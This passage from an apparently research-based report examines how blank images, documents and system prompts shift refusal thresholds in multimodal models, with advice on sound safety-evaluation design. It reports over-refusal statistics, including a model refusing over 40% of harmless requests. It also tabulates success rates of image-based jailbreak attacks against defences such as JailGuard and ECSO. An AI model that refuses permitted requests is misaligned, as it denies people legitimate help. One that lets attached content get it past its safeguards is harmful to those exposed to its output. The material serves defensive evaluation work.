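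Unlike a decoy, smoothing can offer a mathematical guarantee. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends such guarantees to models that generate text, so that changes to an image within certain limits provably cannot defeat the defence. The guarantee does not cover changes to the written request. Extending it to text inputs is still an open problem, because words have no direct equivalent of adding a little random noise to every pixel.

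JailGuard uses variation to detect attacks rather than to vote on an answer. It alters the text or image in several ways, sends each version to the model and measures how much the answers differ (Zhang and Zhang, 2023, *JailGuard*). Large differences suggest an attack. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested JailGuard and ECSO on GPT-4o against four existing attacks that use images in *OmniSafeBench-MM*. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

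| Attack | No defence | ECSO | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS-DJ | 23.0 | 13.2 | 3.1 |
| FigStep | 9.7 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| HIMRD | 12.9 | 5.7 | 10.1 |
| MML | 56.6 | 27.5 | 56.1 |

JailGuard stopped most CS-DJ attacks but had almost no effect on MML, the most successful of the four attacks. ECSO reduced the success rate of every attack, though more than a quarter of the MML attempts still succeeded. JailGuard looks for answers that change when the input is altered, so it can't detect an attack that produces the same harmful answer each time. It could also mistake harmless borderline requests for attacks, because adding a blank image can reverse a model's decision on hundreds of them.

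A noisy picture can also serve as a point of comparison. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety*, calculate the model's scores for each possible next token twice, with the real picture and with a noisy copy, and combine them:

*adjusted score = score with the real picture − α × score with the noisy picture*

The number α sets how much to subtract. The subtraction partly cancels what the model would write regardless of the picture, so the meaning of the real picture has more influence on the answer. In a preliminary test on a Qwen model, the share of unsafe household situations handled correctly rose from 14.5% to 29.1%, and refusals of harmless requests in MOSSBench fell from 5.0% to 3.8%. Both changes are consistent with better discrimination, although the model still missed most of the unsafe situations. The full method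 adds a second model that judges the scene and the request together, and uses that judgement to make refusal words more or less likely at the start of the answer.

This approach suits requests whose safety depends on the picture. When the picture is irrelevant, subtracting the scores for a similar picture might cancel part of the original picture's effect on refusal, but the experiments did not test that.

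### When could a defender rely on it?

Attaching a decoy to every request is not a sound defence for any of the five hosted models. Without ECSO, the decoy did little against disguised attacks, and it made every model refuse more harmless requests. A defender would also have to repeat the tests after each model update, because closely related versions can react to the same picture in opposite ways. The hosted models in the study are already old, and Google retired Gemini 2.0 Flash before the researchers could include it in their detector test.

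The decoy could be a reasonable stopgap if a service has a useful second check that runs only when an image is present and that the operator cannot change. Even then, the operator should attach the decoy only to requests that a reliable detector has flagged. An operator who can change the software should run the check directly on text. ECSO typically costs 1.1 to 2.3 times as much per request as an undefended answer, and dropping the decoy would avoid processing an image.

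A direct test would compare ECSO on text alone with ECSO on text plus a decoy picture. It would include harmful and harmless requests, some plain and some disguised, and the model would see only the disguised version of a disguised request at every step. If the decoy still lowered attack success without a similar rise in refusals of harmless requests, the picture would offer some protection beyond activating ECSO's check.

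Adding noise is easier to justify as a defence, but only against pictures with optimised pixels, and only on models where the operator has measured how noise affects ordinary pictures and borderline harmless requests. It offers little protection when the harmful request is in the text. In Long and colleagues' tests, masking or flipping the picture changed how often LLaVA blocked harmful requests by at most four percentage points.

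## What does this mean for the reliability of safety evaluations?

A refusal rate measured with text-only prompts may not hold once a user attaches a photograph, a search tool adds documents or an agent has built up a long history. Whether a model refuses depends on its whole context, so any of these additions can change the response even if the request stays the same.

### Two set-ups can rank models differently

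Suppose a company is choosing between two models that Zhang and colleagues tested, MiMo-VL-7B-RL with reasoning off and Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, and wants the one that refuses more harmful requests.

| | MiMo-VL | Kimi-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, text only | 93.9% | 72.5% |
| Harmful requests refused, blank image | 69.6% | 86.1% |
| Harmless requests refused, text only | 43.6% | 8.6% |
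| Harmless requests refused, blank image | 20.2% | 28.6% |
| Separation, text only | 1.70 | 1.96 |
| Separation, blank image | 1.34 | 1.64 |

MiMo-VL looks much safer than Kimi-VL with text alone, but adding a blank image reverses the ranking because it makes MiMo-VL refuse less and Kimi-VL refuse more. Kimi-VL distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better in both conditions. MiMo-VL's high text-only refusal rate partly reflects a strict threshold, which also makes it refuse more than 40% of the harmless requests.

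The 22 settings form 231 pairs. In about 50 of them, adding the blank image to the text reverses which setting refuses more harmful requests. Some of these pairs differ by only a point or two, so their reversals could be chance. Ranking models by separation would avoid reversals caused by threshold shifts alone, but the image also clearly lowered the separation in eight settings.

Documents can also change how models rank on safety. In the tests by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, Phi-4-14B was the safest of five models both without documents and with documents on the topic of the question. Qwen-2.5-7B went from third safest without documents to least safe with them, so the test without documents did not identify the riskiest model.

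*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that commercial models with strong results on standard benchmarks did much worse under adversarial testing. Measured safety also depended on the language and on whether the input included images. This is another case in which a single score does not describe a model's overall safety, but it is not evidence about task-irrelevant inputs, because adversarial tests change the content of a request.

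Results may not carry over between model generations. An update can make a model safer with text and less safe with images, or the reverse, so a developer has to compare the two again for each new version.

### System prompts move the threshold too

Most products add a system prompt, which many tests leave out. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that such prompts mainly move the refusal threshold. For a model with a separation of 2.3, the average change in *c* from their answering prompts to their refusing ones would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 73% to 80%, and of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%.

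More precise instructions also made the models refuse more, but not more accurately. A vague prompt named a priority such as safety, an explicit one added conditions for applying it, and the most detailed one also said what to do in uncertain cases. Average *c* fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36 across these three levels, so the models became stricter. The separation stayed almost the same, at 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41.

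Ten of the 13 models answered 850 requests under each prompt, but the three commercial models answered only 28 to 30, so the evidence about commercial models is weaker. *Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar pattern in judgements unrelated to refusal. Manipulations meant to bias the answers reliably moved the criterion in all 14 comparisons where it had room to move, but reliably moved the separation in only three.

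Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. Without refusal rates on harmless requests under the same two conditions, it is unclear whether the model on claude.ai refused more readily, recognised harm better, or both.

A company can also change the threshold on purpose. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model so that its refusal boundary can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk. Tests on an ordinary account would not show how often the model refuses those users. An image could affect the model differently under each of these settings, so a developer should test it with the product's system prompt and settings.

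### How much do judges agree?

Most of these studies use a language model to label the answers. To compare two judges, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For example, Gupta and Tanwisuth had one person check 105 of their judge's labels, and the two agreed on 72 (69%). With six possible labels, chance would have produced about 28% agreement, so kappa was 0.56. Most disagreements were about answers that gave limited, safe help.

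The same judge's labels agreed more with each other than with the person's. Across three differently worded versions of the instructions, the average kappa between its labels was 0.75. Asking one judge several times measures its consistency but can't reveal mistakes it makes every time.

The 95.3% agreement between the two judges in the blank-image study is harder to interpret, because in some settings nearly all answers to the harmful requests have the same label. If both judges labelled 97% of a set as refusals, they would agree on about 94% by chance, so 95.3% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.2. Both judges found almost the same threshold shifts, which is stronger evidence than the agreement rate.

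Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three safety classifiers and found more disagreement. The kappa between LlamaGuard and WildGuard was 0.66, while ShieldGemma's kappas with the other two were 0.47 and 0.48. Overall, LlamaGuard flagged 14% of answers, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%, but the differences were much larger on some topics. ShieldGemma flagged 0.8% of the answers about financial crime, while WildGuard flagged 23%. For chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged 33% and LlamaGuard about 16%.

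A study of irrelevant documents that used only ShieldGemma could therefore miss almost any effect on requests about fraud. The two-out-of-three rule in *RAG-Safety-Bench* limits the influence of any one classifier. All three classifiers also showed broadly the same trends when averaged over many answers.

The decoy study shows how much an absolute success rate can depend on the judge. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the ECSO defence, the main judge scored disguise A's success rate at 83% without the decoy and 10% with it. Another judge scored the same answers at 31% and 3%. Zhang, Guan and colleagues report that absolute rates differed by a factor of two to four across four judges.

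The judges differed mainly over answers that outlined a computer program but left out the harmful details. All the judges' labels showed that the decoy lowered attack success, but the drop was 73 points by the main judge's labels and 28 by the other's. A paired comparison is thus more reliable for the direction of an effect than for its size.

Comparing a model's answers with and without an attachment reliably shows the direction of the effect only if the judge makes similar mistakes in both conditions. An image can change the style of an answer, for instance by making the model remark that the picture is blank. If the judge tends to label such remarks as refusals, the model will seem stricter with the image even when its threshold for refusing hasn't changed.

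### What should count as a refusal?

Researchers have to decide how to count empty answers. Zhang, Guan and colleagues counted them as refusals. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a filter in Anthropic's API left 82–93% of the answers to disguise A empty. The near-zero attack success rate reflects the protection a user of that service would face, but gives little evidence of what the model would do without the filter.

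With newer models, it can be unclear which model answered a prompt. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that prompts flagged by Claude Fable 5's safeguards never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Through the API, evaluators received a refusal unless they had enabled a fallback to Opus 4.8. The same prompt could therefore count as an answer in one test and a refusal in another. If an irrelevant attachment affected the safeguards, the refusal rate would change even though the model's own behaviour had not.

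Failed calls can also distort refusal rates. Some models with reasoning switched on ran out of time or never finished their reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues excluded those requests. In the second run, up to 36 of the 1,319 harmless requests were missing from a single condition. If the model would have refused all 36, excluding them would understate its refusal rate by up to 2.7 percentage points. That is as large as the whole rise in refusals of harmless requests that the blank image caused in InternVL3.5-8B with reasoning on. Longer inputs may cause more failures, so a report should give the number of failures in each condition.

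Some agents refuse only after calling a tool, so a judge who reads only the final message would record a safe refusal even if the agent had already done harm. OpenAI's agent tests for GPT-6 Astra also assess the model's actions. A test of long histories should count refusals before the first action separately from refusals after it.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser found many responses to harmful requests that neither refused nor gave harmful help. In one, Phi-4 called intercepting network traffic illegal and then explained how to protect a network against it. This response would fail a test that counts refusals but pass one that counts harmful answers. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out the opposite problem, that standard tests often score clarifying questions as refusals.

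OpenAI's main measure is the safe completion rate, the share of responses that its policies allow. Safe help rightly counts towards this rate, but a model that refuses everything would also score perfectly. The rate therefore needs to be paired with a measure of helpfulness on harmless requests.

### How many requests are enough?

The uncertainty of a paired comparison depends mostly on how many requests change outcome. Let *p₁* be the share that the model refuses only with the attachment, *p₂* the share that it refuses only without it, and *n* the number of requests. The change in the refusal rate is *p₁ − p₂*, and its 95% margin of error is approximately

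*1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n)*

If 8% of requests flip from answer to refusal and 4% flip the other way, the refusal rate rises by 4 percentage points. With 655 requests, the 95% margin of error is 2.6 points, so the rise is clear. With 100 requests, the margin is 6.7 points, so the result is compatible with anything from a fall of almost 3 points to a rise of almost 11. An experiment with 100 requests would detect a real effect of this size only about 20% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 590 requests.

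An exact McNemar test, which compares the number of flips in each direction, leads to the same conclusion. If an attachment has no overall tendency to push the model towards refusing or answering, each flip is equally likely to go either way. With 655 requests, the example has about 52 flips towards refusal and 26 towards answering. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time. With 100 requests, the split is 8 to 4, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 39% of the time.

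Using the same requests in both conditions makes the comparison more precise. If an evaluator gave the model 655 requests as text and a different 655 with an image, and the refusal rates were 50% and 54%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5.4 points instead of 2.6.

These calculations treat requests as independent. Some harmless OR-Bench requests may be rewrites of the same harmful prompt, which would make the real uncertainty somewhat larger than the formula gives.

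### Ceilings and floors

A large sample does not help much if the model refuses almost everything or almost nothing. Suppose an image moves the threshold by 0.5 standard deviations towards refusal. A refusal rate of 50% would rise to 69%, but a rate of 97% would rise only to about 99%, which is two extra refusals on a set of 100 harmful requests.

The threshold formula does not fully solve the problem, because the correction for rates of exactly 0% or 100% depends on the sample size. A model that refuses every harmful request gets a *z(H)* of about 3.2 on 655 requests and 2.6 on 100. Its measured separation would therefore differ by about 0.6 between the two tests, even if it behaved identically in both.

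Evaluators can avoid ceiling effects by choosing difficult requests, but their selection method can bias the result. OpenAI built its main benchmark for harmful requests around conversations that its existing models had handled poorly, because older tests had become too easy. A new model will tend to look better than its predecessors on this benchmark because it consists of their failures. OpenAI says that the error rates do not represent average use. To test the effect of irrelevant attachments, evaluators should use other models to select borderline requests, so that neither condition starts with an advantage.

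### Repeated runs can disagree

Even at a temperature of zero, a model can give different answers to the same request. The differences were small when Zhang and colleagues ran the models on their own computers.

Hosted models seem to vary more between runs. The decoy study measured ECSO without a decoy twice, once in its main experiment and once in its detector experiment. For disguise B on Gemini 2.5 Flash, attack success was 55% in one and 42% in the other. For disguise A on GPT-4o-mini, it was 68% and 76%. The study used a temperature of zero throughout, but the hosting companies could have changed something between the runs, or the software for the two experiments may have differed.

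Anyone who compared a text-only result from one of these experiments with an image result from the other could have mistaken the difference for an effect of the image. Evaluators should therefore run all conditions in the same period, mix their order and repeat at least the main comparison. Neither the decoy study nor *RAG-Safety-Bench* repeated its whole experiment, and the confidence intervals in the blank-image study do not include variation between runs.

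### What developers report about images

The vision section of the GPT-6 Astra card reports the share of responses classified as safe when disallowed requests combine text and images. Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The section does not describe a control with an irrelevant image, so the score alone does not show whether Astra is better at recognising harmful combinations or refuses more whenever a picture is present.

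The card also compares how safely the models handle harmful requests with how helpful they are on legitimate ones. Repeating that comparison with an unrelated picture attached to every request would show whether the picture changes the models' threshold for refusing.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports a change in safety from Gemini 3.0 Pro of +0.10% for text and −0.33% for images with text. Both changes are tiny, but they have opposite signs, so the text result would not have predicted the image result. The card's description of the image test, an automated check against safety policies, doesn't mention irrelevant images. The card dates from February 2026 and may not reflect the company's current tests, since Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists newer cards, including one from October for Gemini 4 Argon.

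### A practical test

Zhang and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations pair both harmful and harmless requests with an image without content. A useful version of that test needs four conditions, two of them repeated.

| Condition | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Text only, run twice | The starting refusal rate and variation between runs |
| Blank image, run twice | The effect of adding an image |
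| Varied everyday photographs | Whether ordinary image content changes the effect |
| Matched filler, in the image's position | Whether added length could explain the effect |

Each request should appear in every condition, with the same system prompt and settings. About 600 harmful and 600 harmless requests would be enough to detect the four-point change in the earlier example. Both sets should include borderline requests.

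Two judge models from different developers should label the answers without being told the condition. They should use separate labels for refusals because of harm, refusals because of missing information, clarifying questions, safe partial help, harmful answers, empty replies and failed calls. A person should then read the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, since both judges can make the same mistake.

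The report should give both refusal rates in each condition, the number of flips in each direction, the threshold shift and the change in separation, all with confidence intervals. It should also state in advance what size of change would matter. If the interval runs from −3 to +11 points, the test was too small to show whether the image had an effect.

The full OR-Bench sets used in the blank-image study contain 1,974 requests, so running each six times would produce 11,844 answers. These would cost about $260 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about $1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, based on the average costs that Zhang, Guan and colleagues recorded for undefended answers in their own experiments. Two judges would add 23,688 labels, and the human check would probably take more effort than the rest. Newer models and longer reasoning would change these costs, but they are small for a developer.

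### Why not test every variation?

An evaluator could test endlessly many combinations of picture, size, position and system prompt. Five pictures in three sizes and two positions, each under three system prompts, make 90 conditions. With the full request sets, that is 177,660 answers per model. Even if none of the 90 conditions had any effect, four or five would appear to have a statistically significant effect at the 95% level by chance. An evaluator who searched all 90 and reported the worst result would therefore exaggerate the risk.

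The existing results also suggest that testing many of these variations would add little. Changing the size or number of blank images altered the strength of the shift in some models but never its direction. Testing photographs is more useful. The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, and at least one of the three image conditions did so in 20. Some of that increase could be chance, since testing three conditions gives more opportunities for a false positive, but GLM-4.6V-Flash showed a large shift with photographs and almost none with the blank image.

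Testing blank images is worthwhile even though few users send them, because they provide a baseline for tests of real attacks. A blank image lowered MiMo-VL's refusals of harmful requests by 24 points, so a researcher who lowers them by 25 with a specially designed picture has shown almost no effect from the design. Without the baseline, the whole drop would appear to come from the attack.

The additional conditions should reflect how the product is used. Developers should test a service that searches documents with harmless documents both on and off the topic, an agent with realistic histories of different lengths, and a voice assistant with silence and background noise. If the basic test finds a clear shift, the developer can vary the size, position or content of the image to find the cause, and then confirm the result on new requests.
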